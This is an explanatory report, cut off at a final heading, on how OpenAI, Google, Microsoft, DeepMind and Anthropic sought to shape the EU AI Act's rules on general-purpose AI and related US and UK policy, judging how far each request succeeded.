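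France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and proposed almost the opposite of what Slovenia had. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced the Slovenian article with three new ones. These covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. GPT-3 can score CVs, which is a high-risk use, so it would have been covered even if nobody used it for that.

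Under the French text, OpenAI would have had to meet the requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, accuracy and security, and some of the requirements on instructions for customers. The French left out human oversight and automatic record-keeping, which depend more on the firm using the system. OpenAI would also have had to monitor GPT-3 after release, keep its documentation available to national authorities for ten years, and give the agency the information the agency needed to comply with the law. The text protected trade secrets and exempted small and medium-sized companies.

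The French chose a procedure called "internal control", under which no outside inspector would have examined GPT-3. The provider checks its own documentation against the requirements, then checks that it designed and monitored the system as the documentation describes.

Article 4c of the French text would have exempted a provider from all of these duties if it explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions. It had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion would not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". If it learned of significant trends of misuse, it had to act to prevent more. So OpenAI could have avoided the duties, including the duty to help the agency, by forbidding customers to use GPT-3 in hiring, unless it had good reason to expect that agencies would ignore the ban.

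According to Schyns, the Council minutes of 17 May show that the proposal caused considerable debate. Some governments welcomed it, and others wanted the Act to exclude general-purpose AI. The Commission now agreed that the law needed a definition.

Parliament was working on its own version at the same time. Its two lead negotiators on the Act, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, published a draft report in April 2022. They proposed adding two kinds of generative AI to the high-risk list. One was AI that, with little human input, writes complex text such as news articles, novels and scientific papers that a reader would mistake for authentic human writing. The other was AI that makes deceptive audio or video resembling real people. They did not deal with general-purpose systems as a group.

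Other members of Parliament (MEPs) then filed thousands of amendments, which split roughly along party lines. According to Schyns, the Greens and the Left wanted to class a system as high-risk if its uses were "undetermined or indeterminate", which describes GPT-3. The centre-right European People's Party proposed a limited conformity assessment for general-purpose systems, covering risk management, data, transparency, accuracy and security. The liberal Renew group wanted to require only accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from the original provider. The European Conservatives and Reformists, further to the right, revived the Slovenian exclusion almost word for word. Parliament had not settled on a position by the end of 2022.

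The Council did so on 6 December, by then with the Czech government in the chair. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) applies the whole chapter of high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that someone might use in a high-risk way. As written, this went further than the French text, because the chapter includes human oversight. But none of it would take effect until the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a further measure adapting the requirements to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act came into force to do this. It would first have to hold a consultation and study the likely effects, and national governments would keep "the final say".

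The Council had some reason to wait, since nobody had yet shown how a company should assess a system for hundreds of possible uses. Meanwhile, the agency would have all the duties for its CV filter, as it would have under the Slovenian text.

The Council also changed the exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses. A provider now had to exclude "all" such uses, where the French text had said "any", and its response to misuse only had to be proportionate. The Council also exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to create a significant risk. A filter that rejects job applicants by itself would be unlikely to qualify, but a score that a recruiter glances at after reading the CV might. The Council left the details of this exemption to the Commission as well.

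### OpenAI goes to Brussels

In June 2022, while the French text was under discussion, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's official note of the meeting through a freedom of information request and quoted it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, an investigation for TIME. According to the note, OpenAI wanted the Commission to clarify how it classified risk, and wanted to know how OpenAI could help. Its employees were concerned that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, and that more systems would fall into that class "by default".

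A Commission source told Perrigo that officials understood OpenAI to be afraid of "overregulation", like bigger technology companies. The OpenAI employees had said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them. They did not openly ask for lighter rules, and according to the source they "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". The source was anonymous, but the account fits the passages Perrigo quotes from the official note, which contain worries but no proposals.

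In September, OpenAI sent its proposals to Commission and Council officials in a seven-page document called *OpenAI White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. It has no named author. OpenAI told Perrigo in 2023 that it had provided comments on the draft law and an overview of its safety practices "at the request of policymakers in the E.U.", but did not name the policymakers.

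It is plausible that officials asked for the white paper, because they had heard only worries in June and may well have wanted something more specific. If they did ask, the paper was more like testimony than like an unprompted approach. But OpenAI used the paper to suggest replacement wording for the law, which is lobbying whether or not officials requested it.

### The safeguards OpenAI offered

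OpenAI mainly argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could put it to high-risk uses. To support this, OpenAI described how it controlled those uses. Customers reached GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), a connection to OpenAI's own computers, so the company could review who signed up, monitor what they did and stop repeated abuse. It banned harmful or especially risky uses and gave extra scrutiny to "high stakes" applications in law, medicine, politics, finance and civil services.

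In an example about employment, OpenAI said it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might allow a customer to use it to draft a job advertisement that a person would check before publication. The imaginary agency's CV filter would therefore probably have broken OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI also mentioned its non-profit board and some best practices it had published with other labs for releasing language models. It called its approach to the risks of general-purpose systems "industry-leading".

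These were real controls, and a company that let people download its model could not have applied most of them. But OpenAI had chosen them and could change them. It told the officials that it released products with tight restrictions and might "loosen requirements" as it learned how people used the products. This approach may be sensible, but it made OpenAI's current rules a weak reason for a permanent legal exemption.

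The controls also weakened the argument that providers cannot know what their customers are doing. OpenAI could not see how a recruitment agency treated its applicants, but it said it reviewed proposed uses in sensitive fields and monitored customers afterwards. It was therefore well placed to carry out at least some of the duties in the French text.

### No automatic high-risk status

OpenAI told the officials it was concerned that the French text might "inadvertently" cover all its general-purpose systems by default. It believed its protective measures qualified it for the exemption in Article 4c, but it objected to the condition that a provider must not have sufficient reason to expect misuse.

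OpenAI said it was constantly studying how people might misuse its systems. Under the French wording, it could lose the exemption because of that research, while a company that had never looked for misuse could say it had no reason to expect any. The law might thus encourage providers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks".

The point is a good one, because a regulator could have used a statement like Clark's 2019 warning to Congress about GPT-2 against OpenAI. The French wording did not protect providers that ignored obvious dangers, since a company can have sufficient reasons to expect misuse without doing any research. But it also gave no advantage to careful companies that did research the risks.

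OpenAI proposed a different test, under which a provider would be exempt if it explicitly excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took "reasonable mitigation measures". A careless company would have had to do more than add a line to its instructions. OpenAI said it was already doing all three, so it would have had to change little. It did not propose that anyone outside the company judge whether its measures were reasonable. A provider that knew many customers were breaking its rules could have kept the exemption as long as it made a reasonable effort to stop them.

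The new wording would also have replaced the whole paragraph, including the requirement that a provider exclude high-risk uses in good faith. OpenAI quoted the paragraph with an ellipsis in place of those words. It gave no reason for dropping them, but it may have thought its other conditions made them unnecessary.

OpenAI may not have qualified for the exemption anyway. Elsewhere in the white paper, OpenAI wrote that it "generally disallows most use cases" that the Act deemed high-risk, but in December the Council decided that a provider had to exclude all of them to be exempt. The Council also kept the condition about expected misuse.

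### Text that could pass as human

OpenAI also wanted to remove Benifei and Tudorache's amendment on deceptive text, audio and video. It argued that the amendment could make both GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E "inherently high-risk systems" merely because they were "theoretically capable" of producing such material. OpenAI preferred to rely on Article 52, which required people to disclose AI-generated content and which lawmakers could amend if necessary. Providers could then use measures such as watermarks, or keep a way to check whether their system had produced a given piece of content.

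OpenAI cited several safeguards to support its request. It required developers using its API not to mislead people about whether they were dealing with AI. It could verify that an image came from DALL·E, and for the time being it did not allow images of specific individuals to be generated. It said it was confident that output from GPT-3 or DALL·E "does not mislead people".

OpenAI had a strong case against the high-risk classification. A novelist who used GPT-3 to help with a chapter posed little danger, and labelling text as AI-written addresses deception more directly than documenting training data. When OpenAI quoted the amendment, it left out the words limiting it to complex text written with little human input, which made the amendment look broader than it was. But GPT-3 could write a news article from a headline, so the full wording would still have covered GPT-3.

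OpenAI's assurance about misleading people was much weaker. Someone who wants to spread fake news will not label it, and a contract with a developer does little to stop that developer's customers from copying the text and removing any notice. OpenAI described a way to verify images but had no equivalent for text, the output that had worried it enough to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-3 produced better text than GPT-2, so the danger of deception had grown.

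### Safety updates without a fresh assessment

The Act required a new conformity assessment whenever a provider made a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Such modifications included any change that affected whether the system met the law's requirements. OpenAI said it updated its systems frequently and was concerned that the rule would delay safety improvements. It gave the example of a hate speech filter, which may need quick revision because hate speech changes with new social movements.

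OpenAI asked the EU to exempt changes made for safety, as long as the company did not reasonably expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it later had reason to believe such harm had happened or was likely, it would have to undo the change and carry out an assessment before trying again.

This was probably the best of OpenAI's requests. A provider that finds a dangerous fault ought to fix it quickly, and under OpenAI's wording it would also have to reverse a fix that went wrong. But safety changes can have unexpected side effects, as DeepMind had warned NIST about efforts to reduce toxic text. A change like that to the CV filter might lower the scores of applicants who mentioned work for a gay rights charity, and it might be months before either OpenAI or the agency noticed.

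OpenAI probably had less at stake here than in its other requests. It acknowledged in a footnote that, as a supplier of general-purpose systems, it might not need conformity assessments, though its customers might. Under the French text, providers of general-purpose systems would have assessed themselves, although Perrigo described the process that OpenAI wanted to avoid as a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials. Self-assessment could still have taken time, but OpenAI would not have had to wait for an official to approve its update.

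### Narrower rules for schools and employers

OpenAI's remaining objections were to parts of the high-risk list. The entry on recruitment included "advertising vacancies", and one of OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. The entry on education covered systems for assessing students, which might include a tool that helped teachers draft exam questions. OpenAI said both uses carried little risk because a person would review and edit the result.

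It proposed limiting the entries to uses that materially affected a person's education or career. In employment, the list would cover AI systems "intended to make decisions" about whether people were suitable for a job, including systems that screened applications or controlled who could see a vacancy. Systems that evaluated students' performance would stay on the list.

OpenAI was right about job descriptions. A badly written advertisement can discourage good applicants, but a human can also write a bad one, and the employer can read it before publishing it. OpenAI's proposed wording would also have kept the worst kind of advertising on the list, where software shows a vacancy to men and hides it from women.

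The change from systems used "for" recruitment to systems that "make decisions" mattered more. The agency could have argued that its filter only gave scores and a recruiter made the decisions, even if the recruiter never looked at anyone who scored below seven. OpenAI agreed in its explanation that a system should count as high-risk if employers relied on it "as a primary input". But it left this phrase, which would have closed most of the loophole, out of its proposed wording.

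OpenAI also wanted the list of high-risk uses to be easier to change. It supported a faster procedure for adding uses, which could have created more work for OpenAI itself, and welcomed a Czech proposal to let the Commission remove uses that had turned out to be safe.

### What Google and Microsoft wanted

Google had been making a similar case since April 2022, when its vice-president Marian Croak told a conference that the Act needed to distinguish better between the responsibilities of "users, deployers and providers". Google sponsored the conference, and Benifei also appeared there. Schyns takes Croak's remark to mean that only the companies adapting a general model to a specific task, such as the recruitment agency, should have to comply.

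In a paper of 11 July 2022 that Schyns obtained, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-3 two months later. Google said the rules on data, human control and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". It also complained that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose AI. This was an exaggeration, because under that text a firm that built a high-risk product on a general model still had to meet the requirements for that product.

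Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, went further than OpenAI. In an open letter to the Czech presidency that autumn, it said there was "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI. According to Schyns, it argued that nobody could meet any of the high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool was for. That is a fair objection to assessing risks in a particular workplace, but a company can describe its training data or protect its model from hackers without knowing who will use it.

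BSA, a software trade group that Microsoft had created in 1988, sent a letter in September urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. It argued that people mostly used such systems for low-risk purposes, and that the rules would hurt small developers as well as large ones. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who ran an association of small European technology firms, told Schyns that large companies had asked some of its members to sign the letter. His association advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms. The French text would have exempted small firms from the duties on general-purpose systems and given them a right to information from larger suppliers.

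Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and Schyns interprets nearly everything the companies did from that viewpoint. The quotations from the companies' papers are still good evidence of what they asked for. They show that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on the main point, that a general-purpose system should not count as high-risk in itself. OpenAI's requests were narrower than Microsoft's, since OpenAI accepted that the Act would have a section on such systems and tried to rewrite the exemption.

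The larger companies also had far more contact with lawmakers. Schyns counted 28 meetings about AI that MEPs had recorded with Google by mid-January 2023, and 14 with Microsoft. OpenAI was not among the ten organisations with the most meetings.

### DeepMind and Anthropic

Neither Schyns's nor Perrigo's investigation contains evidence that DeepMind or Anthropic lobbied separately on the Act. Schyns mentions DeepMind only as a Google company that had built an AI system able to perform more than 600 tasks, and does not mention Anthropic. DeepMind was following the Act, since it told NIST in 2022 that it hoped American and European rules on general-purpose AI would be compatible. It may have left lobbying in Brussels to Google's public-policy office.

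Neither investigation settles whether DeepMind or Anthropic asked for changes. Schyns used documents released by the Commission and the Council, Parliament's records of meetings, and interviews. He did not go through the answers to the Commission's public consultations, which could include a submission from DeepMind. Anthropic did not exist when the Commission consulted on its policy paper in 2020, but it could have commented on the proposal in 2021.

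## Did governments do what the labs asked?

The EU gave OpenAI most of what it had asked for in September 2022. The AI Act does not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, but it does impose duties on their makers that were not in any 2022 draft. The United States and Britain both set up public bodies to test AI models, which is close to what Clark had been urging Congress to do since 2018. Both countries let companies refuse the tests. It is much less clear whether any of this happened because the labs asked for it.

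### A negotiating position and a law

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position on the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It still had to agree a common text with the Council and the Commission (Mondaq, *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*). Perrigo was therefore premature in reporting, six days after the vote, that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text". That December, The Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) comparison still set out the three institutions' versions side by side.

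The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024. It differs from Parliament's version on nearly every point OpenAI had raised, so the critics who spoke to Perrigo were judging a text that lawmakers later changed.

### General-purpose systems get their own chapter

The French draft exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI had asked for a change so that providers would not lose the exemption merely because they had reason to expect misuse.

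Parliament abandoned the French approach and wrote a separate Article 28b for "foundation models", powerful systems that are trained on large amounts of data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Their makers would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and write documentation. Makers of generative models would also have had to prevent illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Perrigo described these requirements as fewer than those for the high-risk class. An OpenAI spokesperson told him that the company supported the new category.

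The 2024 law renamed the category "general-purpose AI models" and covered it in a separate chapter, Chapter V. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack.

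Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of that, so OpenAI would have had only the basic duties for it. Most outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, above the threshold.

Article 25 would cover the agency in the earlier example, which used GPT-3 to score CVs. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must help, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

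This exception is more generous to providers than the one OpenAI proposed. OpenAI had offered to replace the condition about expected misuse with two others, regular assessments of misuse and reasonable steps to prevent it, but the exception includes none of the three. A provider could forbid hiring uses, do little to enforce the ban, and still refuse to help the agency under Article 25. It would only have to supply the basic information that Article 53 requires.

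Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, read OpenAI's white paper for Perrigo and summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety practices but objected as soon as anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum. Chapter V did make some such practices, including testing and documentation, a legal minimum, which OpenAI had not asked for in 2022.

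### Text that could pass as human

OpenAI wanted Parliament's lead negotiators, Benifei and Tudorache, to drop their amendment classing some generative AI as high-risk. Parliament left the amendment out of its 2023 position, and the law doesn't include it either. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo. She thought OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to hide its financial interest in weaker rules.

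OpenAI had suggested relying on the Act's transparency article instead. Lawmakers did so, but also made the article stricter. Under what is now Article 50, providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are deepfakes. People who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless somebody has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it.

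Chander was therefore right about the classification, but the law also requires OpenAI to mark its text, which in 2022 it had not shown it could do. OpenAI had named watermarking as a measure the article could require.

### Safety updates

OpenAI wanted to make safety updates without repeating the conformity assessment. This was its best-argued request, but also its least successful. The European Parliament made no such exception. Its Amendment 455 required a new assessment of high-risk systems "whenever they are substantially modified", and Article 43 of the law has the same rule.

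Under the law's definition, a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment. A company could therefore describe in advance how it would keep a hate speech filter up to date, but it could not do so for a fault that nobody had imagined, which is when a quick repair matters most. Most providers of systems on the high-risk list do their own assessments, so the delay may be short.

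### Job advertisements and the new exemption

OpenAI got both of the clarifications it wanted. It had feared that "advertising vacancies", on the original high-risk list, covered a tool for writing job descriptions. The law refers instead to placing "targeted job advertisements", which is about who sees a vacancy. In education, the law covers software that evaluates what students have learned, so a tool that helps a teacher draft exam questions should not be covered.

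Lawmakers did not accept its suggestion that the employment entry should cover only systems "intended to make decisions". The law lists systems that analyse and filter job applications, whoever makes the final decision.

In 2023, Parliament also added a general exemption for systems on the list that posed no significant risk. Leufer told Perrigo that excluding systems that merely help people decide "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". A company that wanted to use Parliament's exemption would have had to notify a public authority, which could object within three months.

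The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out the version that became law. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One of four conditions must apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
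- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The agency's CV filter remains high-risk, even though it arguably meets the last condition because its scores prepare for a recruiter's decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work, and scoring applicants does this. A program that only sorts CVs by language would probably be exempt.

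Leufer's reading is therefore right about OpenAI's mild examples but not about the loophole in its proposed wording. The final procedure is easier for companies, because a provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. The provider must write down its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in a public database. Companies may still find the exemption hard to use. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* describes the Commission's interpretation as narrow and warns that splitting a system into modules will not get around it.

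### What applies in December 2026

The EU is introducing the Act in stages, and in July 2026 it postponed the stage that had worried OpenAI most. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved several deadlines. The main dates are now:

- **2 February 2025:** the bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, took effect.
- **2 August 2025:** Chapter V began to apply to new general-purpose models. Providers of older ones have until August 2027.
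- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, and most of the transparency duties began.
- **2 December 2026:** the duty to mark AI-generated content reached systems already on sale before August. New bans also began on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, will begin.
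- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk duties will reach AI built into regulated products.

The high-risk duties for hiring and education were originally due in August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Parliament and the Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. They did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

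So in December 2026 the agency can sell or use its CV filter without meeting any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. If it puts the filter on the market before December 2027, it may never have to meet them, because they will apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2030 to comply. OpenAI has already had duties under Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, for over a year, although its staff were worried about the high-risk class when they went to Brussels in June 2022.

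The 2026 amendments were stricter about the help that a general-purpose provider owes to a firm like the agency. They specified that this includes information about known faults and access for testing, and they allowed fines for refusing it. This duty is also part of the postponed rules, and a provider can still avoid it by ruling out high-risk uses.

### Did OpenAI change the law?

Perrigo thought OpenAI's lobbying "appears to have been a success". The result did match OpenAI's requests, but that is weak evidence of influence if the result was likely anyway. Suppose lawmakers had an 80 per cent chance of dropping the automatic high-risk class without OpenAI's lobbying, and a 90 per cent chance with it. An observer who saw them drop it would then learn very little about OpenAI's influence, because the lobbying made that outcome only one-eighth more likely.

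This would probably have happened anyway. Slovenia had proposed excluding general-purpose systems seven months before OpenAI first met the Commission, and Google and Microsoft were asking for much the same in 2022. In October, the U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) raised similar objections, which Washington could already press regularly through the Trade and Technology Council. Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, had also criticised the EU Council's plans that August, but its concern was open-source models, and OpenAI's models were not open-source.

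OpenAI sent the white paper to the Commission and the Council, but the amendment on deceptive text came from Parliament. Benifei and Tudorache were still proposing a high-risk class for AI-written text in February 2023, five months after OpenAI objected. MEPs may have heard OpenAI's argument some other way, but the white paper alone does not explain why they changed their minds.

The Council received the paper, but the position it adopted three months later kept the condition about expected misuse. The position also included an exemption for "purely accessory" output that was close to what OpenAI wanted, though the Czech government had begun to loosen the rules on the high-risk list in July, before OpenAI sent the paper.

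Unusual requests are a better test, because a lobbyist's influence is easier to trace when nobody else wants the same thing. Two of OpenAI's requests were fairly distinctive, but neither became law. One was a three-part test for exempting providers, and the other was a rule that would have let companies make safety updates freely if they undid the harmful ones.

By March 2023, ChatGPT had made the Commission's original approach look "somewhat antiquated", according to Fortune (2023). That approach left general-purpose systems alone and required little of chatbots. Millions of people were now using ChatGPT, and lawmakers began to write rules for the model itself, regardless of how it was used. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. They failed, which suggests that even the governments of large countries could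 not simply have those rules removed.

OpenAI may have ended up with more duties than under the French draft it complained about. That draft exempted companies that forbid high-risk uses from all the duties on general-purpose systems, and OpenAI believed it already qualified. Chapter V has no such exemption.

OpenAI also kept lobbying after 2022. It showed Commission officials ChatGPT's safety features on 31 March 2023. In May, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then said it had no plans to leave. If OpenAI influenced the later drafts, these contacts may have mattered more than the white paper. Perrigo's documents show what OpenAI wanted and whom it told, but he quotes no official who changed a clause because of OpenAI's lobbying. OpenAI probably gave some extra support to a position that more powerful parties already held.

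### NIST got the job but little of the money

In the United States the labs asked mostly for public spending. In April 2018 Clark suggested that Congress give NIST the main role in measuring AI. Congress partly did this in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. The act required NIST to support research on measuring AI and to write a voluntary risk framework, which OpenAI and DeepMind later commented on. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023.

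Clark was one of many people asking for this. Barbara Comstock announced her NIST bill two months after his suggestion, and in 2019 President Trump ordered the agency to plan for AI standards. Measurement was also already NIST's job, and it had been testing face-recognition software for years before Clark first spoke to Congress.

NIST's funding did not keep up with its new role. Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), an April memo, compared the agency's budget requests with what it received. Congress last met a request in full in the 2020 budget round, which led to 12 new AI posts at the start of 2021. Staffing had been flat since early 2022, and funding stagnated between the 2022 and 2023 budgets. NIST requested an extra $25 million for AI in its 2021 budget, but only an extra $5 million for 2024.

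Anthropic wanted Congress to add $15 million and 22 posts to NIST's AI work. This included NIST's own request, to which Anthropic was adding $10 million and about 11 posts. It said that 22 posts would double the agency's AI staff, which implies that NIST had only about 22 people in that programme. Anthropic warned that its figures were approximate because some budgets combined AI with other work. It also asked for a place to test large language models, based on NIST's face-recognition tests. Developers would use it voluntarily to find dangers before release and to compare their models with the best available.

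In March 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for a new AI institute at NIST, while cutting the agency's total budget by about a tenth. That was less than Anthropic had asked for, and it came long after ChatGPT had made AI a political priority. There is little sign here that the labs had much influence over Congress's spending.

The labs also had mixed success with NIST's risk framework. OpenAI asked NIST to add alignment with human values and intentions to its principles, but the final list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI does not include it. DeepMind's Belias objected to a definition of safety that left out a system's benefits, but NIST's final definition also leaves them out. She also suggested a version of the framework for general-purpose AI. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024, but President Biden had ordered it to do so in October 2023, so its publication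 is weak evidence of DeepMind's influence.

### Testing models before release

The case that the labs had some influence is stronger for testing. In November 2023, seven months after Anthropic's memo, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate advanced models. It put the institute inside NIST, the agency Clark had been recommending for five years. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release.

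The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. The center continued to make voluntary agreements with companies and evaluate models, including Chinese ones.

Clark was early and persistent, and few people in Washington were asking for the same thing in 2018. But the government announced the institute during a summit on AI safety in Britain, which had just founded its own, so rivalry or cooperation with London may explain the timing better than Clark's writing does. Clark also told Senator Klobuchar in 2022 that companies alone should not control researchers' access to their systems. The result falls short of that, because a company can still refuse access under a voluntary agreement.

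### The shared computer and the lost office

The NAIRR, the public computing resource for academics, grew out of a campaign by Stanford University, where Fei-Fei Li and others called for a "national research cloud". The 2021 law that gave NIST its new role also created the task force to plan the NAIRR, several months before Anthropic announced itself publicly. Anthropic's submission in 2022 and Clark's testimony that September therefore supported a plan already under way.

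The task force reported in January 2023 that the NAIRR would need $2.6 billion over six years. A year later, the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot, which relied partly on gifts from industry. These included $30 million worth of computing and support from the chip maker Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed access to their models. The pilot gave academics useful resources, but Clark had wanted a public computer partly to make universities less dependent on companies.

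The CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the NAIRR permanent, lapsed at the end of 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The White House backed the NAIRR in its AI plan that July, and the National Science Foundation began looking for an organisation to run it, but it remained a pilot through 2025. Clark had also asked Congress to fund the CHIPS and Science Act in full, but it did not. The Act authorised more than $15 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but the foundation received about $9 billion.

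Congress did not adopt Clark's idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to reopen it, but the final spending law did not include the money. The Government Accountability Office had created its own science and technology team that January, which gave Congress some of the same help without a new agency.

OpenAI's firmest request to the American government was for an authoritative opinion that training on copyrighted work is legal. This also failed at first, as the patent office summarised the public's comments in October 2020 but did not settle the question. AI companies won partial victories in court in 2025, but the judges were ruling on arguments from companies other than OpenAI.

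### Britain built a testing institute

DeepMind had asked less of the British government. In March 2023 the government announced that existing regulators would apply broad principles to AI, with no new law for the time being. This suited DeepMind, which had discussed voluntary standards with visiting members of the House of Lords in 2017, but both parliamentary committees had also advised waiting.

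The following month the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it was still testing new models in December 2026. DeepMind did not ask for such an institute in its evidence to the parliamentary inquiries of 2016 and 2017. Clark had argued for something similar in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Jess Whittlestone, then a Cambridge researcher. British officials therefore had an argument for government testing well before ChatGPT, though they may have had other reasons for acting in 2023.

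All three labs promised in June 2023 to give Britain early or priority access to their models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) sets out DeepMind's arrangement in more detail. In it, DeepMind promises the institute "priority technical access" to its most advanced models, along with joint research and more exchange of technical information. The voluntary agreement lasts 36 months and is not legally binding.

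Britain moved faster than the United States on public computing. After a review chaired by Google's Zoubin Ghahramani, the government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025. Google probably had some influence through him, though he also had university colleagues who needed the computers.

### Requests and outcomes

In the table, "weak" means others were asking for the same thing and would probably have got it anyway. "Some" means a lab, or someone who worked for one, made a fairly specific case early or from an influential position, though other causes are plausible.

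| Request | Outcome | Evidence that the labs made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| EU: no automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems (OpenAI, 2022) | Granted in 2024, with separate duties in Chapter V | Weak: Slovenia, Google, Microsoft and the US government wanted the same |
| EU: new test for exempting providers that forbid high-risk uses (OpenAI, 2022) | Not adopted; Article 25 has a looser exception, from the duty to help other firms | None: the Council kept the old condition after receiving the request |
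| EU: no high-risk class for human-like text and images (OpenAI, 2022) | Granted, but providers must mark AI-generated content | Weak: OpenAI wrote to the Commission and Council, and Parliament made the change |
| EU: safety updates without a new assessment (OpenAI, 2022) | Refused, though providers can plan changes in advance | None |
| EU: narrower rules for hiring and education (OpenAI, 2022) | Mostly granted; software that scores applicants stays high-risk | Weak to some: the Council added an exemption three months later, but was already loosening the rules |
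| US: a measuring role for NIST (OpenAI, from 2018) | Granted in law in 2021 | Weak: members of Congress and the White House had similar plans |
| US: more money for NIST (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2019–23) | Up to $10 million for a new institute in 2024; total budget cut | Weak |
| US: alignment in NIST's principles (OpenAI, 2022) | Not adopted | None |
| US: public testing of AI models (OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2019) | Institute at NIST since 2023; companies take part voluntarily | Some: Clark asked early, often and for the same agency |
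| US: the NAIRR (Anthropic, 2022) | Pilot since 2024, far smaller than planned | Weak: Stanford and Congress began it before Anthropic was known |
| US: a revived Office of Technology Assessment (OpenAI, 2018) | Not revived | None |
| US: an official opinion that training is fair use (OpenAI, 2019–20) | Not given; two trial judges partly agreed in 2025 | None |
| UK: voluntary standards before regulation (discussed at DeepMind, 2017) | Largely followed in 2023 | Weak: both parliamentary committees had heard the same from others |
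| UK: bigger public computers (review chaired by a Google executive, 2023) | Isambard-AI opened fully in 2025 | Some: the chair held a senior post at Google, but universities wanted the same |

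## How much of this contact could the public see?

OpenAI's staff first testified to Congress in November 2016, but federal disclosures show no OpenAI lobbying of Congress before the last quarter of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law. This does not necessarily mean OpenAI broke a rule, because US law defines lobbying more narrowly than most people would. The public learned what OpenAI had asked for in Brussels in 2022 only because a journalist requested the documents.

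### What counts as lobbying in Washington

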